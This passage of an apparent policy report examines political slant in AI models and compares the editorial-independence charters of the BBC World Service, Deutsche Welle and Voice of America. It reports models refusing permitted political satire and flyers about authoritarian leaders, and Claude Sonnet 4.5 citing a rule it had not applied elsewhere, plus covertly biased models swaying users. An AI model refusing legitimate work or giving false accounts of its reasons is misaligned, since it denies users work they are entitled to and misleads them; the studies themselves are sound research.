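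Colville and colleagues asked the website for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. In all six attempts, its top recommendation was a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two universities, one of which has worked with Xinjiang's government on publicity. The website never mentioned that university's involvement. Similar questions about Tibet and Taiwan produced several international sources instead. The researchers could not establish a link between the other university and the Xinjiang government, so the recommendation may reflect only what the search returned. Even so, a user who followed it would join the kind of trip that officials use to improve Xinjiang's image.

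### What derivative models inherit

Few developers train a model from scratch. In the first half of 2025, 39 percent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, were built on a Qwen model. Many licences for Chinese models don't require developers to name the original, so people who use a derivative may not know where it came from.

Abeja, a listed Japanese company that has received 100 million yen from Japan's economy ministry to develop AI, built a model on Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked the model in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, it briefly listed the allegations and added China's denials. One answer identified Alibaba Cloud as the model's developer and included the sentence "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." When asked about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the model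 acknowledged Japan's control, but when the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it answered that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times.

Japan was therefore funding a company whose model could produce arguments against Japan's territorial position. Abeja had no evident motive for this. Retraining a model thoroughly is expensive, and a company that makes tools for factories and offices has little reason to test how its model answers questions about Xinjiang.

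Malaysia's NurAI gave answers that reflected more than one government's views. Zetrix, which runs Malaysia's online government services, built it on DeepSeek-V3 with help from DeepSeek's engineers, and Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised it at its launch in August 2025. Zetrix presents it as aligned with Islamic law and as an alternative to both Western and Chinese models. But its answers in Malay and Indonesian about China's international reputation were entirely positive. Its Malay answer on whether Xi Jinping is a dictator advised against hasty judgement and presented this as an Islamic perspective. It also cited Islam in an answer that objected to supporting Taiwan's democracy.

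NurAI's answers on other subjects followed local politics. When Colville and colleagues asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on gay rights, the model emphasised the suffering of gay people. In Malay and Indonesian, it urged gay people to reform. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 also answered questions about its own country differently depending on the language. In English it described abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable.

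Small changes in a prompt's wording could also bring back the original model's answers. NurAI gave a balanced account of "the history of Taiwan as its own country", but when the researchers wrote "it's" instead of "its", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. They believe the typo made the model fall back on DeepSeek's training, but with so few repetitions, the change could also be due to chance. Models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek also showed signs of guidance, so the problem isn't limited to countries that are close to China.

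### How American models write about the United States and China

American models are biased too. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared two American models with two Chinese ones on 60 political issues. Half were issues about China taken from American news, and half were issues about the United States taken from Chinese news. The researchers combined each issue with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel, and three ways of describing the issue. They used every prompt in both English and Chinese, so each model received 36,000 prompts.

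Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text's stance on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly critical. Its ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 500 texts. Each score in the table is the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from Lim and Röttger's figures.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
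|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

The scores should be compared with one another rather than with zero, because foreign news focuses on a country's failings and a fair text about Chinese cyber-espionage will be critical. The American models were more favourable to the United States than the Chinese models were, in both languages, and more critical of China. The language of the request also made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini was more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than DeepSeek was when prompted in English.

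Across all 60 issues, language changed the models' stance slightly more than the developer's country did, whereas Pan and Xu found that country affected refusals more than language did. Both can be true, because companies decide what a model should refuse and can enforce that in every language, while its tone on the subjects it will discuss may depend more on the text it learned from. Refusal rates also depend on the subjects chosen. DeepSeek refused fewer than 4 percent of Lim and Röttger's requests, which covered issues in the news, but 36 percent of Pan and Xu's, most of which covered subjects that China censors.

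The developer's country had a greater effect on American issues, such as US influence in Latin America and economic policy. An audit of an American model that used only questions about China would miss much of this effect.

### The same policy with a different sponsor

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, tested for uneven standards by changing a single sentence. He described two dull but useful policies, a shared platform for customs paperwork and another for reporting cyberattacks. He then added that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy and asked four models to score it from 0 to 100. These are the average scores for both policies together:

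| Model | United States | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked for reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

All three American models scored the same policy lower when China or Russia supported it. This could be fair, because a country might sensibly hesitate to report its cyberattacks through a system that Russia backs. Claude's scores partly fit that explanation, since its penalties were much larger for the cyberattack platform than for the customs platform, where Russian support lowered the score by only one point. But the explanation doesn't account for Gemini, which scored the customs platform 48.5 points lower when Russia supported it, although the description said that national tariff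 rules would stay the same.

The American models treated the EU about as well as the United States, so they favored a group of allied countries rather than only their own government. DeepSeek was the most even-handed of the four when it gave only a number. But when Chupilkin also asked for a short justification, it gave lower ratings to policies sponsored by China as well as those sponsored by Russia, which is hard to explain as a simple bias toward Beijing. He collected only ten answers for each combination of policy and sponsor, so small differences are weak evidence, but the large ones are unlikely to be due to chance.

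A Russian model did not favour its own side either. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models rival national accounts of 109 historical events and asked which was correct. GigaChat-Max, from Russia's state-controlled Sber, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64 percent of the time. One of the researchers works at Sber's AI division. On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81 percent of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 most often called the two equally correct.

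Salnikov and colleagues could easily override these preferences with an instruction. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose China's account at least 92 percent of the time. Asking the models to be unbiased changed their answers much less. A deployer can therefore add a national slant with one sentence but probably can't remove one that way.

None of these comparisons included a model that a European company had trained from scratch, such as one of Mistral's. They show how the tested models treat the EU, but not whether a European model would be more even-handed.

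### Reluctance to criticise authoritarian leaders

American models may favour their own country's side and still hesitate to criticise its rivals. The evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models, including one of Meta's, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. The requests covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

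On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 percent about the permissive ones. The requests came from Australia and in English, so the models weren't complying with the law where the user was. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
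| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers that the Oversight Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused every flyer against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. When it refused to criticise Turkey's president, it cited a rule that covered "any political figure, regardless of country". It had not applied that rule to Trump, so a user who asked only about Turkey would have received a false explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

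The Oversight Board fears that models are spreading repressive speech laws to people those laws don't cover. Several of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the king, which lends this some support. The models may also have been trying to protect people, because someone who hands out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. That would explain why most models refused flyers more often than limericks, but not why they refused requests about Taiwan, where people can criticise the president freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan but only 7.5 percent about the other permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan as contentious.

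The Oversight Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and the models that gave them were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive places, but usually because of the danger to protesters. An American model can therefore give opinions unfavourable to Beijing and still refuse to write a flyer for a critic of Beijing.

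On this test, DeepSeek's refusal rates were close to those of Llama and Gemini 3 Pro. These figures may understate DeepSeek's refusals. They are averages over five countries, so its refusal rate could be higher for China alone, and the Oversight Board used the models through American cloud services, which leave out any filters on DeepSeek's own website.

### Do slanted answers change minds?

Chatbots instructed to persuade can shift people's political opinions. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, December 2025) reports experiments during elections in three countries. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters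 about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were around 10 points.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, also published that month. Conversations with the models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message, and between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims. If that holds for foreign policy, soft propaganda should work better than hard propaganda, because it supplies factual claims rather than slogans.

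These participants talked with a model that was openly arguing for a position, whereas people who use an exported model usually want information or help with a task. An experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, presented in 2025, comes closer to that situation. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans discussed unfamiliar political topics with a model that was either neutral or secretly given a liberal or conservative bias by the researchers. Those who talked with a biased model tended to move towards its bias, even when it conflicted with their party affiliation. Many foreign users know similarly little about Xinjiang or the South China Sea.

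None of the three experiments measured how an exported model's ordinary slant affects foreign users over months of use. The effect could be smaller than in the experiments, because most people rarely ask about politics and can check other sources. It could also build up if the assistant gives the same account every time the subject comes up. Colville and colleagues also suggest that users who notice propaganda among the facts may reject both.

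### What answers can reveal about intent

The tests show that models differ in what they refuse, what they leave out and whom they favour, and that many of these differences vary with the developer's country or the user's language. They provide much weaker evidence about the causes. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Lim and Röttger likewise treat their findings about developers' countries as descriptive, because they could not separate the effects of a company's choices from those of its training data.

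Asking a model about its own behaviour doesn't help. Claude cited a rule it did not follow, and Abeja's model professed support for Beijing although its Japanese makers had no evident reason to want that. Asking for reasons can also change the behaviour being studied. When Chupilkin asked DeepSeek to justify its scores, its average score for policies with Russian support fell by 33 points.

The evidence of intent is strongest for refusals by Chinese models, because some of it comes from outside the models. China's published rules specify what companies must prevent, and the refusals concentrate on subjects that Chinese censors suppress elsewhere. Even so, a single refusal does not show whether officials ordered it.

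No comparable law explains the pattern in American models, and the results don't all favour one country. The same companies' models favour the United States in one test and decline to criticise Xi Jinping in another. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that neither the state-media research nor the Oversight Board's study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. When she asked the companies about the findings, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

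A test that finds no slant would not rule out intent either. Researchers mostly ask about subjects they already know to be sensitive, and a developer that wanted to hide a slant could train its model to answer those questions well. To find out what a company meant its model to do, investigators would need its instructions to the people who rate answers, its correspondence with officials, and versions of the model from before and after a suspected change.

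## Charters at the BBC World Service and Deutsche Welle

Users can rarely tell from a model's answers whether a government asked for them, and listeners to state-funded radio have long had a similar problem. Some democracies deal with it by setting out in law, before any dispute arises, what the government that funds a broadcaster may decide. A charter is the founding legal document that sets a public broadcaster's purposes, standards and independence. Ministers can fund the broadcaster, define its purpose and have a say in which audiences it serves. Editors decide what goes into the news, and ministers can neither instruct them nor easily dismiss them. The state still hopes to gain soft power from the broadcaster.

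### The BBC's duty to refuse instructions

The BBC works under two documents. The UK government's *BBC Charter*, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice, runs from 2017 to the end of 2027. The UK government's *BBC Framework Agreement* (2016), a contract between the BBC and the culture secretary, adds detail. The charter prevails if the two conflict.

Article 3 of the charter requires the BBC to be independent in carrying out its mission, particularly in editorial and creative decisions and in managing its affairs. The article's second paragraph makes that independence subject to the rest of the charter, the agreement and the general law, any of which can limit it.

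Article 20 requires each board member to exercise independent judgement, "neither seeking nor taking instructions from Government Ministers or any other person". The ban on seeking instructions covers a board member who asks an official what would be acceptable. The article doesn't bind ministers, so a culture secretary who phones to complain about a programme doesn't break it, although the agreement commits the secretary to the BBC's independence.

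The government is further removed from decisions about individual stories. The board appoints the director-general, who is also editor-in-chief and has the final say on those decisions. The state's auditor can examine how the BBC spends its money but cannot question the merits of an editorial judgement.

Under the charter, news should be "duly accurate and impartial". "Duly" leaves room for judgement, so the BBC need not find an opponent for every settled fact. The charter also requires the BBC to reflect British "culture and values to the world", and for news it names those values as accuracy, impartiality and fairness. These are not distinctively British, and a minister who wants more patriotic coverage cannot cite them in support. This is one way a national product can carry national values, provided the values concern how to report and not which side to take.

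Two exceptions apply to the output itself. Any minister can require the BBC to broadcast an announcement or, in an emergency, a whole programme. The culture secretary can also forbid it to broadcast any matter, and the agreement puts no limit on the subject. Ministers must give these orders in writing, and the BBC may tell its audience about them. In 1988 the government used an earlier version of the power to keep the voices of Sinn Féin and several other Irish republican and loyalist organisations off the air. The BBC complied, but it told viewers about the restriction and had actors speak the words.

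### What the Foreign Secretary decides

The BBC sets the World Service's strategy and budget, but it must agree the service's objectives, priorities, measurable targets and list of languages with the Foreign Secretary. It also needs the Foreign Secretary's agreement to open or close a language service. The BBC's chair and the Foreign Secretary, or people they nominate, meet at least once a year to compare results with the targets, which cover reach, quality, impact and value for money. The BBC also needs the Foreign Secretary's consent before making an arrangement with a foreign government.

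Alongside these powers, the agreement guarantees the BBC "full editorial and managerial independence and integrity" in running the service. The Foreign Secretary can therefore influence whether the BBC broadcasts in Korean, but not what its Korean bulletins report. A government could still let foreign policy determine who hears the bulletins, however fair they are, by pressing for services in its rivals' languages and letting those in its allies' languages close.

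The licence fee, which British households pay to watch television, has supplied most of the World Service's money since 2014. The BBC's agreement with the government set a minimum World Service budget of £254 million a year, but only until 2021/22. The government can also fund specific projects, and since 2016 it has used such grants to support new language services. It must cover a project's full cost, and the project must be compatible with the BBC's editorial independence. Because each grant is for a set period or purpose, a government that dislikes the coverage can decline to offer another.

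### Who hears a foreign listener's complaint

A listener in Nairobi who thinks a bulletin was unfair can complain to the BBC, which must have a complaints procedure for World Service content as well as for its British programmes. A British viewer who is unhappy with the BBC's reply can usually take the complaint to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which can order remedies and impose fines. Ofcom doesn't regulate World Service content, so the listener's complaint normally ends with the BBC.

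The charter does not rule out a challenge in the British courts, but few people abroad could afford one. The BBC must also take account of its foreign audience's views when it reviews the whole service, at least once every five years. But that audience has little power to enforce the World Service's standards and depends on British institutions to do so.

### Deutsche Welle's act and its boards

Germany governs its international broadcaster, Deutsche Welle, through a statute. Deutsche Welle publishes an English translation that includes amendments up to December 2004. The act openly gives the broadcaster soft-power tasks, which are to present Germany as a cultural nation and "a free and democratic constitutional state" and to promote the German language. Deutsche Welle is also meant to provide a forum for German and other points of view.

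The Deutsche Welle Act requires reporting to be "comprehensive, truthful and factual", and comment to be separate from news and carry its author's name. Under the same paragraph, staff should remember that their programmes affect Germany's relations with other countries. An editor could read that as a reason to check a story twice or to drop it, and the act doesn't specify which.

Two boards stand between the government and the newsroom:

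- The Broadcasting Board has 17 members. The federal government appoints three, and the two chambers of parliament elect two each. The other ten come from churches, the Central Council of Jews, employers, unions, universities and similar bodies. It elects the director-general for six years and needs a two-thirds majority to dismiss one.
- The Administrative Board has seven members and supervises management and money, but has no say in planning programmes. The government and the two chambers choose one member each, and the Broadcasting Board elects the other four from the civic groups.

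Members of both boards must represent the general public and take no instructions. The director-general alone is responsible for programmes. The Broadcasting Board can rule afterwards that a programme broke the act's principles, but it may not check one before broadcast unless there are already clear signs of a breach.

The federal government can intervene only if it thinks Deutsche Welle is breaking the law. It must first identify the breach in writing and allow time to correct it. If it then issues an order, Deutsche Welle can challenge the order in court. Anyone, including a foreign listener, can complain about a programme, and the director-general has a month to reply. A dissatisfied complainant can then go to the Broadcasting Board, which is also part of Deutsche Welle.

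### A plan the government comments on in public

Deutsche Welle writes a four-year plan of its goals, target regions and audiences, and updates it every year. It publishes the draft so that people in Germany and abroad can comment. The federal government has six weeks to respond, and parliament should take up the plan within two months. The Broadcasting Board then adopts it with the Administrative Board's consent. Deutsche Welle may reject the comments, but has to explain why.

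The government's response to the latest draft, in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf der Aufgabenplanung 2026 bis 2029* (2026), shows what this permits. The government wanted Deutsche Welle to choose countries for their lack of free media and their importance to Germany and Europe before considering how many people it could reach. It also asked for clearer reasons for the choice of priority countries, more effort to reach people outside the young, educated and urban audience, and an independent evaluation. The response comes closest to editorial matters on antisemitism, where the government expects Deutsche Welle to apply its codes of conduct strictly and report with care.

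This is a lot of advice from a funder, and some of it plainly serves German foreign policy. But the government accepted that the decision is Deutsche Welle's, because the constitution protects broadcasting freedom. The draft and the response are both public, so anyone can look for places where Deutsche Welle gave in to the government in the final plan, which they couldn't do if an official had spoken privately to an editor.

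According to Deutsche Welle's *Entwurf der Fortschreibung der Aufgabenplanung 2022 bis 2025 für das Jahr 2025* (2024), the Broadcasting Board adopted the broadcaster's task plan for 2022 to 2025 only in early 2023.

### Appointments, renewal and money

Ministers choose five of the BBC board's fourteen members: the chair and one member each for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They must hold an open competition, and the devolved governments must agree to the last three. A parliamentary committee questions the candidate for chair but has no veto. The board appoints the other nine members from names proposed by a nomination committee. The chair leads that committee, so the government's choice of chair can affect most of the other seats.

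Removing a chair is harder, because the culture secretary must consult the board and conclude that the chair is "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. The more realistic risk is a chair who is too close to the government from the start. Richard Sharp resigned in April 2023 after an inquiry found that he had applied without disclosing his contact with Boris Johnson, then prime minister, about Johnson's private finances. The inquiry concerned his appointment, not any broadcast, but it damaged the BBC's claim to be independent of the government that had picked him.

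State bodies choose a minority of the members on each of Deutsche Welle's two boards, but one official can still influence the broadcaster in several ways. The newspaper Politik & Kultur notes that Wolfram Weimer, the federal commissioner for culture and media, sits on the Broadcasting Board. Deutsche Welle's subsidy also comes from his budget, and his office is drafting the reform of its act.

The BBC's charter expires about every ten years, and the BBC then needs a new one from the government it reports on. Both houses of Parliament must debate the draft, but the charter doesn't require them to approve it. The UK government opened the current review in December 2025 with a Green Paper, *Britain’s Story* (2025). It describes the BBC as a source of soft power, singles out the World Service's 42 language services as vital, and guarantees that the next charter will protect editorial independence.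 The options include changes to the charter's length and to the board's independence from government.

The Green Paper also criticises the BBC for "serious editorial and operational failings" and considers making it explain more of its editorial decisions. Some of this is ordinary accountability, but ministers are judging the BBC's journalism while they decide its powers and funding, and its journalists have to cover those same ministers. The public consultation closed on 10 March 2026. Ministers planned to publish their proposals later in the year and bring in the new charter on 1 January 2028.

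A permanent charter would end this recurring pressure. The argument for renewal is that it gives the public a regular chance to change a broadcaster that has served it badly. Limiting what each review covers might preserve that chance while giving the broadcaster less to lose.

The law governing Deutsche Welle has no expiry date, but parliament can amend it at any time. The government considers the broadcaster's mission too broad and wants to narrow it. The director-general, Barbara Massing, has warned against making it too narrow, according to a news agency report, *DW-Intendantin Massing warnt vor zu engem Auftrag für Auslandssender*.

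A government can use funding to influence a broadcaster without mentioning any particular story. The culture secretary sets the British licence fee, currently for at least five years at a time, after consulting the BBC. The agreement allows the secretary, with the Treasury's consent, to give the BBC less than the fee raises. The BBC's income from the fee has fallen by more than 30 percent in real terms over ten years, according to the UK government.

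Deutsche Welle is more exposed, because parliament sets its subsidy every year. The subsidy rose by nearly €100 million between 2018 and 2025, and the government has now warned against expecting steady increases. Editors and outsiders can't be sure whether a cut has purely fiscal motives, so the possibility of one may make a newsroom cautious even if no minister intends it to.

One outside assessment suggests that the British and German arrangements have worked so far. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) sorted 118 million state-media articles using ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, governance and editorial control. All the British and German articles came from outlets it rates as independent. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled,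 although an American statute protects the agency's journalists and they have gone to court to enforce that protection.

### Does honesty serve the sponsor?

Governments accept these limits partly out of self-interest. The usual argument for them builds on Nye's point that government propaganda is rarely credible. If a broadcaster reports its sponsor's failures, listeners have more reason to believe its reports of the successes.

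An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Foreign listeners think there is a 50 percent chance that a government's policy succeeded. An independent broadcaster reports success 90 percent of the time when the policy worked and 10 percent of the time when it failed. A captive broadcaster, whose government controls its reporting, announces success every time a policy works and 80 percent of the time when one fails. Suppose that listeners know these rates, and that each broadcaster covers the same 100 policies, half of which worked:

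| | Independent broadcaster | Captive broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| True reports of success | 45 | 50 |
| False reports of success | 5 | 40 |
| Belief in success after a report of success | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 50 ÷ 90 ≈ 56% |
| Belief in success after a report of failure | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% | 0 ÷ 10 = 0% |

Good news from the captive broadcaster raises listeners' belief by only about six points, because they would probably have heard it whatever had happened. They also have little reason to tune in.

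However, honest reporting improves the sponsor's reputation only if its policies work more often than foreigners expect. The independent broadcaster also reports failure 50 times, and each time belief in success drops to 10 percent. Averaged over all 100 reports, belief is 50 percent with either broadcaster. If 70 of the 100 policies had worked and listeners still started from 50 percent before each report, average belief would be about 63 percent with the independent broadcaster and 52 percent with the captive one. If only 30 had worked, the figures would be 37 and 48 percent, and the government would do better with the captive broadcaster.

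Even a government with a good record will sometimes be tempted to lie. Once listeners trust a broadcaster, one false report of success is enough to make them 90 percent confident that it is true, so a government gains the most from lying when trust is highest. Repeated lies would erode that trust, but the minister who benefits from the first may have left office by then. This is the best reason to protect independence by law instead of relying on each minister's judgement of the national interest.

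### Persuasion without independence

State media without a charter can also persuade foreigners. In an experiment cited by Li and colleagues, Mattingly and colleagues (2025) showed people in 19 countries real messages, chosen at random, from the Chinese and American governments' media. The Chinese messages strengthened the belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. They moved the average participant from slightly preferring the American system to slightly preferring the Chinese one. When the two governments' messages competed directly, the Chinese ones were more persuasive.

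These results conflict with the claim that only honest broadcasters persuade, but are consistent with the arithmetic, which assumes that listeners know how each source behaves. Listeners who mistook the captive broadcaster for the independent one would be 90 percent sure of success after each of its 90 favourable reports. Someone who sees a few messages in an experiment may know little about the outlet or China.

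The messages may also be largely true. China's economy has grown enormously, and an outlet can persuade people by reporting that growth and omitting the political prisoners. Independence should matter more when people have followed a source for years, can check its claims and have alternatives. The experiment did not test this or compare independent and government-controlled reporting of the same events, so it can't show how much credibility a charter adds.

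A sponsor's self-interest is therefore a weak guarantee of honesty, especially if the audience doesn't know who sponsors what it reads. Many users of exported AI models don't know this.

State media can sway language models as well as people. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media before asking about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the models had received, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

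Training data may also be losing the independent reporting that could balance such material. In the English web text that Li and colleagues examined, state media made up only about 0.2 percent of pages in 2025, but controlled outlets produced 93 percent of those state media pages, up from 39 percent in 2013. They attribute the latest jump mainly to independent outlets blocking web crawlers far more than controlled outlets have.

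## Voice of America's legal firewall and its test in court

The British and German arrangements depend partly on governments being willing to follow them. In 2025, officials who wanted to abolish similar protections took charge of Voice of America (VOA), the US government's best-known foreign broadcaster. VOA's protections, known as a firewall, are legal rules that bar officials from interfering with content the state pays for. Courts have since ruled against the administration several times, but in October 2026 VOA was broadcasting in eight languages, down from 49 before the cuts.

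### Accurate news and government policy

VOA went on the air in 1942 and promised its first listeners the truth, whether the news was good or bad. Henry Loomis, a later director, oversaw the drafting of its charter, which President Eisenhower approved shortly before he left office, according to VOA. Congress made the charter law in July 1976. Its three principles now appear in the U.S. Code's *Standards and principles*:

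1. VOA must be a reliable source of news, and the news must be "accurate, objective, and comprehensive".
2. VOA must represent America as a whole, with a balanced account of its thought and institutions.
3. VOA must present US policies "clearly and effectively", along with responsible discussion and opinion on them.

The first and third principles can conflict. VOA might present a bombing campaign effectively by explaining the president's reasons at length, but to report it comprehensively, VOA would also have to mention the civilians it killed. The law partly resolves this conflict by requiring VOA to discuss policies as well as present them, and by providing for editorials that give the government's views. A newsroom can report the policy and what its critics think of it, and leave the advocacy to the editorials.

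The International Broadcasting Act of 1994 added requirements that all US-funded foreign broadcasting be consistent with "the broad foreign policy objectives of the United States" and meet the highest professional standards of broadcast journalism.

The US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which oversees VOA and funds sister networks such as Radio Free Asia, emphasizes policy. Its spokesman Alex Nicoll, quoted in CJR's *VOA's Legal Fight for Independence* (2026), said that taxpayers' money "must support broadcasting that reflects US policy and the interests of the American people". He added that the agency must ensure VOA follows its charter, which he described as requiring accurate journalism that clearly presents US policies.

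The agency's position has some basis in the text, since VOA must present policy. But presenting a policy doesn't require leaving out objections to it, and the charter expressly asks for discussion. A broadcaster can also serve a broad objective, such as promoting free expression abroad, while reporting that a particular policy has failed.

### One sentence of law

The firewall clause, section 6204(b) of the U.S. Code, is one sentence long. It requires the secretary of state and USAGM's chief executive to "respect the professional independence and integrity" of the agency and its broadcasters, but it doesn't define "respect" or mention the president.

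Earlier law was more specific. *Memorandum Opinion* (Howell, 2020), a federal judge's ruling in a previous dispute, traces the firewall to a 1973 act on Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty. In 1985 Congress told those stations' overseers to avoid even the appearance of involvement in daily decisions, but it left that rule out of the 1994 act. In 2021 Congress tried to add the words "editorial independence" to the broadcasting standards. The amendment placed them before "the semicolon" in a passage where six paragraphs end in a semicolon. The editors of the code couldn't tell which one Congress meant, so they never added the words.

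USAGM's own guidance, *Editorial Independence* (2025), is clearer. It bars everyone in government, including the agency's chief executive, from choosing stories or influencing how journalists cover them, but leaves the chief executive free to decide on resources, strategy and programming priorities. By law, the chief executive also divides the money among the networks and, after consulting the secretary of state, decides at least once a year which language services to add or drop.

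The law also gives officials a legitimate way to deal with bad journalism. Every year the chief executive must have outside experts, fluent in the language where possible, review each language service. They check at least 10 percent of the content from a chosen week of the previous year, and Congress receives a list of the problems. Because the review happens after publication, officials can find bias without controlling the next bulletin.

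### A board to protect the director

In 2016 Congress replaced the agency's governing board with a single chief executive, after members of both parties criticised the board's weak management. Michael Pack, the first person the Senate confirmed for the job, took over in June 2020. Agency and VOA officials soon sued him, alleging that he had interfered in newsrooms and tried to remove journalists whose work did not suit President Trump. Two weeks after they sued, the agency repealed its regulation on the firewall.

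In November 2020, in *Turner v. U.S. Agency for Global Media*, Judge Beryl Howell granted part of the injunction the plaintiffs wanted. She barred Pack and his aides from interfering in personnel decisions, communicating with journalists or investigating their content, except as the law and internal procedures allowed (D'Alesandro, 2021). According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, she rejected the claim that VOA journalists lose their free-speech rights because the government pays them, but did not hold that they have the same rights as other journalists.

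Congress then amended the law in December 2020 to limit the chief executive's power, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for Global Media* explains. Nobody can now appoint or remove VOA's director without a majority vote of the International Broadcasting Advisory Board. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the board has seven members: the secretary of state and six people whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three of the six may belong to the same party, and the board needs four of the six for a quorum.

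A president could still get his way with these numbers. Three members of his party and the secretary of state would make four votes out of seven, if the secretary votes, as the statute seems to allow. But the Senate would first have to confirm his nominees, which takes time and happens in public.

### Dismantling VOA, March 2025 to April 2026

On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered USAGM to shrink to the minimum required by law. The agency stopped VOA's broadcasts, dismissed contractors and placed 1,042 employees on leave, according to #SaveVOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, which VOA staff compiled for their campaign to restore the broadcaster. Trump also removed six of the advisory board's seven members that year.

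The White House accused VOA of "leftist bias". Kari Lake, whom Trump had chosen as a senior adviser to VOA, wanted to abolish the firewall. The *Complaint* (2026) filed by Barry Newhouse, Ayesha Tanzeem and other VOA journalists quotes her testimony to a House committee in June 2025 that VOA's content "should be in alignment with our foreign policy". A month later she objected that the president "couldn't pick up the phone and stop them".

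Her argument has some force. Taxpayers fund VOA and can vote out a president but not an editor, and a broadcaster that answered to nobody could become biased or careless. But Congress is elected too, and it chose to have a firewall, which is meant to prevent what Lake described in her complaint about the phone call. VOA is also subject to annual content reviews.

On 22 April 2025, Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the administration to stop dismantling VOA and resume its programming. Eleven days later, an appeals panel suspended the parts of his order that covered staff and the sister networks' grants but left the duty to broadcast in place, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Abramowitz v. Lake*. The plaintiffs soon alleged that the agency wasn't complying. In June, Lamberth declined to hold it in contempt but ordered monthly progress reports.

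VOA therefore had a court order to broadcast while most of its staff remained on leave. The agency had recalled a handful of writers and editors in May to produce limited content in Persian, Pashto, Dari and Mandarin.

In August 2025, Lake told VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, to accept a lower post or lose his job. Editor and Publisher's *Appeals court says VOA director was fired illegally* reports that he refused and she dismissed him. She also tried to cut hundreds of jobs that month, but Lamberth suspended the layoffs.

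On 7 March 2026 Lamberth ruled that Lake lacked the legal authority to serve as acting chief executive. He voided her actions in that role between 31 July and 19 November 2025, including the layoffs. On 17 March he ruled that the wider dismantling of VOA was arbitrary and unlawful, and ordered the agency to reverse it. The order required more than a thousand employees to be brought back, but on 1 April an appeals panel suspended that requirement while the government appealed. The panel left in place the finding that the cuts were illegal. By then the agency had made Lake its deputy chief executive.

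### What the journalists allege about Persian and Mandarin coverage

These rulings dealt with jobs, budgets and Lake's authority, but *Newhouse v. U.S. Agency for Global Media* concerns VOA's journalism. Four VOA journalists, the writers' association PEN America and the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders filed the suit on 23 March 2026, alleging that officials censored VOA's news and replaced some of it with propaganda.

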